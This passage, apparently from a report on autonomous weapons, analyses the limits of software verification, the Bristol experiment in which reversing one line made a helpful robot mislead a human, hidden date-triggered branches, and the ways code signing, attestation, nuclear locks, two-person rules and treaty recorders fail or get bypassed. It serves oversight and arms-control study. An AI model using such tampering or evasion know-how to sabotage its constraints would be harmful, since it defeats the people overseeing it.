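To prove this, suppose a program, A, could always answer the question. Then a second program, B, could take the code of any program and use A to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. Let B run for ever if A answers yes and stop if A answers no. Now give B its own code. If B stops, A must have answered yes, which makes B run for ever. If B runs for ever, A must have answered no, which makes B stop. Both cases are contradictory, so A can't exist.

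Englert and colleagues extend this to a question that matters more for weapons, which is whether any input can make a program reach a particular line of its code. They show that no algorithm can answer this for every program, even among programs that always finish quickly. For any program, one can build a tester that runs it for as many steps as the tester's input is long and jumps to a marked line if the program stops within that time. Some input reaches the marked line exactly when the original program stops, so an algorithm that answered the new question for every program would also solve the halting problem.

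Englert and colleagues describe drones that police convoys of self-driving vehicles. Each drone reads a convoy's control software and must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. A right choice always exists, and the drone has all the information, but no program can make that choice correctly every time. The researchers conclude that promises of weapons that always act morally are false.

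The conclusion is correct for weapons that have to judge arbitrary software, but few weapons do. The hospital robot, for example, has to calculate a line of fire rather than judge software. The theorem also rules out only the possibility of a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent engineers from proving properties of a particular program, as Englert and colleagues accept. They also acknowledge that their examples may be artificial.

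Logic with a finite number of states is always decidable, because a search through them must end. The repaired firing rule has eight states, and a rule with 20 two-way conditions has about a million. Every real computer has finite memory and so a finite number of states, but for large programs the practical obstacle is usually how many there are. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

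The argument is a bigger problem for an inspector. Suppose a builder who can't be trusted hands over a large program, and the inspector has to decide whether it contains a hidden branch that releases the weapon on a certain date. This means deciding whether the program can ever reach a particular line, and no general method can always answer that. Englert and colleagues mention real programs with hidden features, including viruses that became active on particular dates.

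They would prefer that nobody develop these weapons, but if anyone does, they want regulators to require the builder to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and always ends. An inspector could reject any program that came without a valid proof, including some harmless ones, and so would not need a method that works for every program. The inspector would still have to confirm that the weapon contains the program the proof covers, which is one purpose of signed software.

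Englert and colleagues also worry that governments might use the theorem as an excuse and describe an unlawful attack as a mathematically unavoidable exception. That excuse would not apply if a weapon fired after a stop command because its builders had used an exclusive-or, since they could have found the fault by checking four states.

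## Protecting the constraints from alteration

A proof about a weapon's program stops applying once someone changes the program, and a harmful change can be very small. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing one line of code. Winfield had earlier helped build the original consequence engine, which Dennis and colleagues rebuilt and verified.

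The experiment took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. One played a human in a guessing game, and the other played her assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, only one of them correct. Only the assistant knew which was correct when the human walked towards one of them.

About once a second, the assistant's "ethical layer" went through four steps:

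1. It considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button.
2. It inferred the human's goal from the direction she was walking in, and predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that she would go wherever the assistant pointed.
3. It scored each predicted outcome.
4. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, it carried out the action with the best score.

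The score, q, depends on d, the predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

The score reaches one half at a distance of 0.25 metres, and the factor of 10 makes it rise steeply around that point. At the wrong button, d is 0, so q = 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. One metre from the button, q = 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), which is over 0.99.

The layer calculates this once for the human and once for the assistant. A single line then sets the final score, and Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it:

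| Final score | Behaviour | If the human heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's q | Helpful | The assistant does nothing | It points to the correct button |
| Assistant's q | Selfish | It goes to the correct button and blocks her | It goes to the correct button and ignores her |
| Minus the human's q | Harmful | It points to the wrong button | It does nothing |

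In the harmful version, an outcome scores about −0.08 if it puts the human on the wrong button and about −1 if it leaves her a metre away. The first score is higher, so the assistant chooses to mislead her. This requires the same predictions as helping her did.

The published traces show three repetitions of each condition, which is enough to show that the change works because the experiment was not meant to estimate a failure rate. The "human" was a robot programmed to follow the pointing, so the experiment does not show how often real people would take bad advice. A desktop computer controlled both robots over WiFi, so an inspector who examined only the assistant robot might not have found the altered line.

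### Are explicit rules a weak point?

Winfield (2016) wrote in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) was no longer sure, and doubted that engineers should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

Winfield's reason was that the rules take up so little code. In his separate reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he called those few lines "a single point of vulnerability". He conceded that any robot can be hacked, but argued that the consequences are unusually dangerous when someone alters the ethical rules. Erica Neely, another co-author, pointed out while discussing a different argument that almost any object can be misused, and that nobody bans heavy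 objects because someone might drop one from a window.

The case for keeping explicit ethical rules despite the risk of tampering is stronger for weapons than for cars. A driverless car without explicit ethics contains no score that an intruder could reverse to make it seek out pedestrians. But the robot near the hospital has a machine gun with or without the hospital rule, so removing the rule would not make it safer.

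The Bristol layer chose the assistant's actions, so reversing its score made the assistant seek harm. The hospital rule only vetoes shots that the targeting software proposes, so reversing it would permit no shot that deleting it wouldn't also permit. If someone deleted the rule, the robot would fire whenever the software proposed a shot (P). If someone reversed it, the robot would fire only when the software proposed a shot that the original rule forbade (P and not C).

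Readers of Winfield's blog suggested spreading ethical checks throughout the robot, so that no single edit could reverse them all. This makes an attack harder, but it also makes verification harder, because engineers can check a few lines in one place much more thoroughly than many lines scattered throughout the robot. Another idea was to merge the ethical score with the score for effectiveness, so that reversing the combined score would also make the robot bad at its task. This protects only against attacks that reverse the score's sign.

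### Asking a server to confirm the rules

Winfield's original remedy was an authentication server. The robot would contact this server over a secure connection to get the cryptographic ticket it needed to switch on its ethical functions.

In the 2016 version of the Bristol paper, a failed check would disable the robot. In the later conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), it would disable only the robot's ethics, and the robot would carry on without them. This is reasonable for the assistant in the game, which stands still unless its ethical layer gives it something to do. In the hospital robot, the same response would remove C from the formula and leave P.

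A weapon also can't rely on reaching a server, because the enemy may be jamming the radio. Jamming would disable the weapon under the 2016 rule and remove the constraint under the 2018 rule.

Vanderelst and Winfield themselves doubted that a server would deter determined hackers, who might steal the keys. In 2016 they also doubted that it would deter designers who want an unethical robot. They concluded that engineering can't guarantee that a robot's ethics are secure and that government regulation is also necessary.

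### Signatures, start-up checks and attestation

A weapon can check its own software without a radio link if the builder signs it. Signing works in four steps:

1. The builder runs the finished program through a mathematical function that produces a fingerprint, a number of fixed length.
2. The builder uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
3. The weapon stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them.
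4. Before installing an update, the weapon calculates the fingerprint again and refuses the update if it doesn't match the signature.

The minus sign in the Bristol experiment is one character, but adding it would change the fingerprint completely. Signing therefore detects any alteration, however small, by someone who doesn't have the secret key.

Signing doesn't detect mistakes or hidden features that were already in the program when the builder signed it. The hospital robot's lost-link mode, which never calls the machine-ethics component, would have a valid signature. Signing would even preserve the fault, because a unit in the field that noticed the fault couldn't install its own correction.

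A start-up check repeats the test each time the weapon is switched on. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on. This catches software that someone replaced while the weapon was in storage. The check misses changes made in working memory after start-up, which matters for a gun that stays on for weeks. It also has to reject old versions, which still have genuine signatures even if engineers have since found serious faults in them.

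Designers must decide what happens when the check fails. If the weapon refuses to arm, a damaged file could leave a ship undefended against a missile. If it arms anyway and only displays a warning, a hurried crew may ignore the warning. An intermediate design would let the weapon run a second, signed copy of the software from protected memory.

Attestation lets a device prove which software it runs. When the weapon starts up, a protected chip records the fingerprints of its software. The inspector later sends the weapon a new random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints together with that number and returns the result. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one. The inspector then compares the fingerprints with those of the program that engineers verified.

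This check detects a weapon running a program other than the verified one, even if the builder signed that program. It doesn't show that the verified program is good, or that nothing has changed since the chip took its measurements. The inspector also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A correct answer proves only what is running on the computer that contains the chip, so someone still has to examine the wiring to confirm that this computer controls the gun.

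### A separate processor and its evidence

Builders can also put the constraint check on its own small computer, between the main computer and the firing circuit. The main computer can send the smaller one a request to fire but can't change its memory. The hospital rule then stays intact even if an intruder takes over the targeting software or a careless supplier updates only the main computer. One of Winfield's readers proposed a similar design, in which a separate processor wired directly to the motors would shut them down if it predicted harm to a human.

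The separate computer's checks are only as reliable as the data it receives. If it relies on the main computer to report whether the line of fire is clear, a corrupted main computer can always report that it is. The separate computer therefore needs its own map, position estimate and reading of where the gun is pointing, each of which adds cost and code. The reader accepted that such checks might become as complex as the robot's main function because "computation is cheap". But complex checks are hard to verify, and a check as complex as the targeting software would lose the simplicity that justified separating it.

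Every firing request also has to pass through the separate processor. If a maintenance connector or an emergency mode can reach the firing circuit directly, the processor never receives the request.

### Settings, maps and other files

Signing the code doesn't protect a 200-metre radius around a hospital if the radius is stored in an unsigned settings file, because someone can change it without changing the program's fingerprint. Vanderelst and Winfield also worried that a user or support engineer might change such settings, deliberately or by mistake. They would prefer a robot with no adjustable ethics settings.

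That would be impractical for a weapon, because commanders revise the rules of engagement from one mission to the next. A compromise is to let the settings tighten a rule but not loosen it. For the hospital robot:

radius in use = the larger of 200 metres and the setting

A setting of 500 gives a radius of 500 metres, and a setting of zero gives 200 metres. The 200-metre minimum is now part of the signed code, so changing it requires a new signature. The firing exercise on the empty range, for which the radius was set to zero, would need a separate training version that works only with practice ammunition.

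The same protection has to cover every file that can change the verdict. If someone removes the hospital from the map, the software can't apply the 200-metre radius around it. Arkin's certainty thresholds, necessity ratings and activity fields would also need protection. If a weapon recognises targets with a neural network, the network's parameters are also stored as data, and replacing them could make the software classify ambulances as trucks.

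Builders can sign all the files that define the constraints and have the weapon record their fingerprints before each mission. But maps must change often, sometimes within hours, so more people will need authority to sign them. An authorised person can also sign a wrong map, and the weapon will accept it.

### Why nuclear weapons have locks

Decades of experience with locks on nuclear weapons show how hard it is to keep a weapon under control without making it unreliable. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances.

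In late 1960, members of a congressional committee visited American nuclear weapons in Western Europe with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory. Agnew later recalled that at one airbase, German fighter-bombers were carrying American bombs, and the German pilots had virtual control of the bombs (Burr, 2014). He asked the young American guard what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The guard wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

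President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to put locks on all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. The decision is in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). The device became known as a permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters an authorised code. An attached memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, lists four possible purposes:

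- protecting the weapons from a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat
- making the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already served the first purpose at least partly, and that the available equipment could not fully achieve the last. He expected the programme Kennedy chose to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

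People still disagree about which purpose mattered most. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, argues in the mailing-list post *The secret code is 00000000* that PALs were meant for weapons held by allies or close enough to the front for an enemy to capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is probably right about missile crews in the United States, since the 1962 decision concerned weapons in Europe. But Wiesner's third purpose explicitly includes American forces, and Bellovin also mentions the danger of a desperate junior officer at the front.

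Wiesner also addressed the fear that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. He reported general agreement that the equipment would not reduce reliability, but a weapon would be useless if its code didn't arrive from headquarters. If that became a problem, he wrote, the government could give the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the weapons' earlier readiness. So from the beginning, the protection depended as much on who held the codes as on the lock.

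### The eight zeros

The best-known dispute about such codes concerns Minuteman, the American long-range missile that entered service in 1962. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a scholar of nuclear command, has said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. Blair (2004) called the dispute "The Case of the Missing 'Permissive Action Links'" in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*.

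Bellovin objected to calling the Minuteman code a PAL, because a PAL is inside the weapon and the Minuteman code controlled the launcher. He would call it a use control system. The difference matters if someone removes the warhead from its missile, because only a lock inside the warhead goes with it. A lock on the launcher of an autonomous weapon would have the same limitation.

The Air Force denied Blair's account. After the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

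Blair (2015) cited documents in response. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to leave the code switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A 1978 manual did include such a step. The official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 programme that explains the change. The programme was meant to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them, so that the code would arrive only with the launch order.

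The manual alone doesn't prove that the switches stayed at zero during a launch, so Blair relies on the checklist and on his own and other crews' memories for that. More importantly, the command's history shows that the code, whatever its digits were, was already in the launch centre. The lock and its panel worked, but the crew didn't need anyone outside to supply the code, which an outsider wouldn't have assumed.

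Bellovin wasn't surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent a launch. Blair told Burr that for much of the nuclear age, control of the most destructive forces leaned "much more strongly toward always" than toward never. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that secrecy kept even presidents and defence secretaries unaware of the dangers. Independently of Blair, Burr reports that two Sandia scientists warned officials about the risk of accidents in the early 1970s and showed them circuit boards burned in earlier accidents, but the warning took years to affect the weapons in service.

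An auditor who confirms that an autonomous weapon's release override needs a code or a second key also has to find out who knows the code, where the keys are kept, and whether crews store the keys together to save time. Otherwise, the auditor could make the same mistake as someone who saw the Minuteman panel and assumed that headquarters held the code.

### Perimeter, a fallback that preserves retaliation

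The Soviet Union worried about the opposite failure, that an American strike might kill its leaders and leave nobody to order a reply. To guard against this, it built Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s and which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". Much about it is still secret, but according to the usual account, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

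In simplified form:

retaliation = activated and explosions detected and contact lost and crew agrees

A weapon with a permissive action link (PAL) stays locked if headquarters is silent, whereas in the Soviet Perimeter system, that silence is one of the conditions for launching. Perimeter is therefore a fallback mode that keeps attacking after a failure. Its defenders argue that it made leaders less likely to launch on an ambiguous warning, because they knew that retaliation was certain even if they waited.

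The United States handled the same problem by delegating authority. Burr notes that President Eisenhower issued instructions in 1959 that gave others advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and Blair believed that such delegation was extensive throughout the Cold War. Like the Patriot crew's fallback, this one consisted of instructions to people rather than software.

Perimeter still required more than silence, unlike a drone that starts searching for targets as soon as its link fails.

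### The arithmetic of two keys

Nuclear forces also require two people to act. The two launch switches for Titan II, an older American missile, were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Arkin's release override adapts this idea, and builders could also require two people to sign a new version of the constraints.

Suppose each keyholder is available 90 per cent of the time, always agrees to a justified release when available, and agrees to 5 per cent of unjustified requests. Suppose also that the keyholders are independent of each other. For unjustified requests, assume the worst case, in which all of them can be reached.

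| Rule | Justified releases that go through | Unjustified releases that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Two of three | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725% |

Requiring a second key holder to agree cuts wrongful releases to a twentieth of the rate with a single holder, but it also blocks 19 per cent of justified releases. Adding a third holder and letting any two of the three act reduces that 19 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Wrongful releases are then almost three times as common as when both of two holders must agree, though still much rarer than with a single holder.

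Changing the constraints should require two people to agree, but either of two people should be able to stop the weapon alone. If each is independently available 90 per cent of the time, at least one will be available 99 per cent of the time, but both will be available only 81 per cent of the time.

All of these figures assume that the people approving a request decide independently, and differences in rank undermine that independence. Suppose a superior wrongly approves 5 per cent of unjustified requests and then asks a subordinate to turn the second key. The subordinate would normally refuse 95 per cent of such requests. If the subordinate instead goes along with the superior half the time, wrongful releases rise tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5 per cent of unjustified requests, but the console still records two separate consents.

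Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose that in 3 per cent of unjustified requests, an outdated map makes the shot look lawful and all the holders approve it. In the remaining cases they make mistakes independently, and each holder still wrongly approves 5 per cent of unjustified requests overall. Requiring approval from both of two holders then lets through about 3.04 per cent of unjustified requests, and requiring it from two of three lets through about 3.12 per cent. Adding more people who look at the same map would hardly help, because even a unanimous vote can't get below 3 per cent. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 may have had this problem, if the same interference misled both.

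The holders' availability is rarely independent either. If all three use the same radio link, jamming cuts them off together, and the two-of-three requirement may be met no more than 90 per cent of the time.

Designers can restore some independence. The second holder could use a different source of information, such as a patrol near the target, and could answer before learning what the first holder decided. The two holders could also belong to different chains of command. The Department of Defense applies a related principle to nuclear weapons. It bars people with access to Sigma 14, a category of sensitive information about how someone might use a weapon without authority, from serving on two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

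A two-person rule also works only if people follow it. Blair wrote that Minuteman crews had slept on duty for years, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. The Air Force later wanted to permit naps so that it could manage with fewer crews, and the 1977 change in the codes was meant to make that safe. When one officer slept, control depended in practice on the other alone, although the written rule still required two.

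### Unlawful orders from authorised people

Signatures, codes and keys test whether the right person has approved something. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that use control prevents the launch of nuclear weapons "except when directed by competent authority." These controls do not block an unlawful order from a competent authority.

The American president is the clearest case. US nuclear controls concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president authorises it, according to War on the Rocks. As of January 2018, no Cabinet member could curb a president's authority to order a nuclear strike (Jacobson 2018, in *Q&A*). *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. Better codes would not constrain such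 a president, because the authority comes from the president.

In the hospital example, a general could likewise order the builders to remove the rule that stops the robot from firing on the hospital. If two authorised engineers sign the new version and the robot installs it, the signatures are valid, the start-up check passes, and attestation correctly reports the new program. The robot can then fire on the hospital even though every protection has worked as designed. These protections stop unauthorised changes, but only people can refuse an unlawful order from someone with the authority to change the program.

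## Checking other states' weapons: sealed records and treaty proposals

A government can order its own engineers to remove a weapon's rule against attacking hospitals, and other states may never learn of it. If two states agree that a human must decide on every attack, each will want to know whether the other complies, but most of the evidence is in software that neither wants to show.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be easy to check, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for one. A treaty that allows remote control and forbids only attacks the machine decides on is much harder to check. A weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets, then waits for a person's approval, may need only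 a software switch to attack without it. In the notation used for drones, the permitted weapon attacks if P and H and C are true, while the forbidden one does not require H, the human choice of target.

A weapon's hardware can suggest that it is autonomous but cannot rule it out. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) explains that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator is probably meant to work alone, but a weapon with a link may be able to work alone too. Reading the software would help only if the owner allowed it and had not disguised or encrypted the code. Even then, the owner could install another version after the inspectors left. Attestation could show inspectors which program was running during their visit, but not which one the weapon would run in a war.

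Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, so they propose that each state instead keep evidence that a person made the decision in every attack.

### Sealing a record of the decision

Their proposed treaty would ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. It could exempt supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly, but even these would have to wait for a human decision for as long as it was safe to wait. For all the remotely operated weapons that remained legal, the evidence would build up as follows:

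1. The operator's console saves the data from just before the attack up to the order to fire. This includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A recorder at the console calculates a cryptographic hash of this record, the same kind of fingerprint that signed software uses, and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because anyone may know how its hardware and software work.
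3. The console's box sends the fingerprint and the time to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. The weapon's box detects the shot and records its time, along with a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the fingerprints. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If there is good reason to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the fingerprint.

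Once the organisation has its copy of the fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, the state can't change the record without being caught. The organisation can't reconstruct the video from the fingerprint, so the state can keep the video secret until an inquiry.

A thief who stole the organisation's database could learn when and how often a unit fired from the times stored with the fingerprints, although Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". The thief could also guess the contents of a short record. If a record named only one of 10,000 map squares, one of 20 kinds of target and one of 50 operators, it would have 10 million possible versions, and an ordinary computer could fingerprint all of them within minutes to find the match. Video contains enough random detail to prevent this, and engineers could protect a short record by adding a long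 random number to it.

They also want states to reveal only selected details to an inquiry. A single fingerprint for the whole record doesn't allow that, because inspectors need the entire record to check the fingerprint. The console would have to fingerprint the video, the commands and the location separately, so that the state could reveal one without the others.

### One shot near the hospital

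Suppose the robot guarding the road near the hospital belongs to a state that has joined such a treaty. Its console saves a record of the minute before each order to fire.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The camera shows an armed truck, and the software proposes a shot, which the hospital rule blocks |
| 14:02:25 | Two officers turn their keys to release the weapon |
| 14:02:44 | The operator gives the order to fire, and the console's box stores a fingerprint of the last minute |
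| 14:02:45 | The gun fires, and the robot's box records the shot |
| 14:02:46 | The console's fingerprint reaches the robot's box |

Inspectors copy both sets of fingerprints a month later. In the autumn, a neighbouring state claims that the robot opened fire by itself and hit a ward. The treaty organisation asks for the record, recalculates the fingerprint and finds that it matches. The record shows that the operator gave the order a second before the shot, so the robot did not open fire by itself.

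But the record also shows that the software had forbidden the shot and that two officers overrode it. In disproving one violation, the state has supplied evidence of a possible war crime. It might prefer to claim it had lost the record, but the fingerprint would still prove that the record had existed.

Gubrud and Altmann didn't design their scheme around overrides, but it would catch this one because the officers turned their keys within the minute that the console saved. If they had released the weapon an hour earlier and nobody had cancelled the release, the record might not show that. To show it reliably, the console would have to save the position of every switch and the current mode, as well as the commands.

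If events had gone differently, the boxes would have held different evidence:

| What happened | Console's box | Robot's box | What inspectors could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link failed and the robot fired by itself | No entry | A shot, but no fingerprint from the console | No recorded human decision led to the shot |
| An officer made up an order ten minutes later | An entry at 14:12:45 | A shot at 14:02:45 | The order came too late to have caused the shot |
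| Somebody edited the video in the state's archive | The original fingerprint | The same fingerprint | The video is not the one the console saved |
| A shell destroyed the robot before the inspection | An entry at 14:02:44 | Lost with the robot | Somebody gave an order, but nothing confirms what the robot did |

The second row depends on accurate clocks, although a ten-minute gap can tolerate much larger errors than the one-second gap in the original case. A clock that gains or loses one part in a million drifts by about 0.09 seconds a day, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions could disagree by a second after six days. Jamming may also cut off the satellite signals that normally correct the clocks. The robot's box could avoid the problem by using one clock to record both the order's arrival and the shot.

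### What a valid seal leaves open

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the record was true. If an outdated map showed the hospital in the wrong place, the console would seal the error. A dishonest state could also feed its console staged pictures, which is one reason inspectors would have to check how technicians had installed the boxes.

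A record of a human decision doesn't show that the decision was a good one. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they don't. They criticise the American directive for making the operator's "selection" of a target decisive without explaining whether saying "go" to the only target on the screen would count as selection. The sealed record would help by showing what was on the screen and for how long. An inspector who saw an operator approve 40 targets at two seconds each would have reason to doubt that anyone was deciding, though the video can't show what the operator was thinking.

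An undeclared autonomous mode leaves no trace until somebody uses it. A state could keep one in reserve for a major war, when it might no longer care about inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann accept that risk but argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. Their argument is plausible for swarms that attack warships but less convincing for small drones, since one company near Kyiv could test its guidance with a single car on a dirt road.

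Small drones cause other problems. The scheme requires states to register every remotely operated weapon and fit it with a recorder, which would be very hard for an army that buys drones by the million. A one-way attack drone also destroys its recorder when it explodes, so every successful attack would look like the last row of the table. Inspectors would still have the console's record, but if the drone had no operator link, like the one Ukrainian officials described in Zaporizhzhia, they would have only wreckage to examine.

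### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, whose Bristol experiment turned a helpful robot harmful, and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed another kind of recorder. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they argue that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

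The ethical black box is more useful for fallback logic because it documents the machine's behavior, while Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes mainly document human actions. If the hospital robot fired by itself after losing its link, the glass boxes would show that no order had preceded the shot. The ethical black box could show that the robot fired because it had switched to its lost-link mode and never called the machine-ethics component.

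It would also be more sensitive, because a continuous log reveals what the sensors can detect and how certain the software has to be before it fires. Flight recorders work well partly because airlines and manufacturers usually want to know why an aircraft crashed, whereas an army accused of an unlawful attack may not want anyone to find out what happened. Engineers could reduce this second problem by combining the two ideas. The robot would fingerprint its log every few seconds and include the previous fingerprint in each new one, so that nobody could remove part of the log without breaking the sequence. The log itself would stay with the army until an inquiry.

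Neither recorder prevents a weapon from firing. Gubrud and Altmann's console sends its fingerprint to the weapon after the order, so the fingerprint only documents the order. If the weapon had to receive the fingerprint before firing, withholding it would prevent a shot, but an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming the link.

### Testing, control and deterrence

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that no testing regime could make such weapons controllable, because testers can try only a sample of the situations an enemy might create. They say that no number of passed tests can establish that a weapon will do only what its commander intended, and that states should ban these weapons instead of testing them.

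The premise is sound, but it doesn't rule out every autonomous weapon. A gun that can fire only at fast incoming missiles, for a few minutes over open sea, can do little that its commander wouldn't expect.

The argument is much stronger for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they could be used without seriously risking unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It wants them banned however well they perform in tests. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

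One objection to a ban is that nobody could verify it. Gubrud replies that checks can deter violations without catching every one, because a government considering an illegal attack has to fear that inspectors will ask for the record of that attack. He might also add a quota of random inspections and visits to factories and bases, and he expects states' own intelligence services to notice any large programme.

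Random inspections become effective when violations are frequent. If inspectors open 5 per cent of all records and can recognise a violation whenever they see one, they have a 5 per cent chance of catching a single violation, a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of fifty. Inspecting records cannot catch violations by a weapon that has no recorder.

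Gubrud also wrote in 2014 that the military benefits were too "uncertain and hypothetical" to be worth the risk of exposure. The benefits look more real now that jamming defeats so many radio-controlled drones, so deterring a government would take a greater risk of exposure.

Deterrence works only on people who are choosing whether to break a rule, so it can't prevent accidental faults in a weapon's lost-link mode. Gubrud's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that a ban would be unenforceable, but not to the claim that the weapons are uncontrollable.

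States also regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those Gubrud and Altmann mention on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets. But these weapons leave distinctive injuries, and an inspector can't tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

### What the Geneva text requires

None of these recording schemes is part of the UN negotiations. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons revised its text repeatedly. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026, before the final report that the group adopted overnight on 4–5 September. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS has the following provisions:

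- **Human control:** "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to keep the weapons' use and effects within the law.
- **Limits:** states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, for instance by learning during the mission.
- **Deactivation:** states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
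- **Testing:** states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review any modification that significantly affects how they select and engage targets.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a radio deactivation command but no timer would satisfy the clause, even though a drone that lost its link to jamming couldn't receive the command. A weapon that has a timer but can't be recalled would also satisfy it. The draft doesn't mention release overrides or say which constraints must still apply after a change of mode. Like the American directive, it also leaves unclear whether changing a setting counts as a modification.

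Before September, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", which could suggest that something other than a human might exercise the control. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The group also dropped a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The loss matters for verification because inspectors can check a rule about manufacture in peacetime by visiting factories, but can check a rule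 about use only after an attack.

The drafts changed even more on traceability. The December draft didn't mention it, but the July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC called that paragraph essential. The adopted version drops all four terms and the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A duty to make weapons traceable would have been the natural basis for requiring a recorder.

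The group settled one point that helps to cover hidden modes. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The American directive is instead based on which modes the builders intend. Under the group's description, a drone with a dormant search mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner said that operators always chose the targets. But the capability is in the software, which foreign inspectors can't see.

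The December draft has no provisions for verification between states. It encourages them to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and leaves each state to investigate possible violations through its own "internal mechanisms". The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, doesn't mention inspections either. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

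### The November conference and the states' positions

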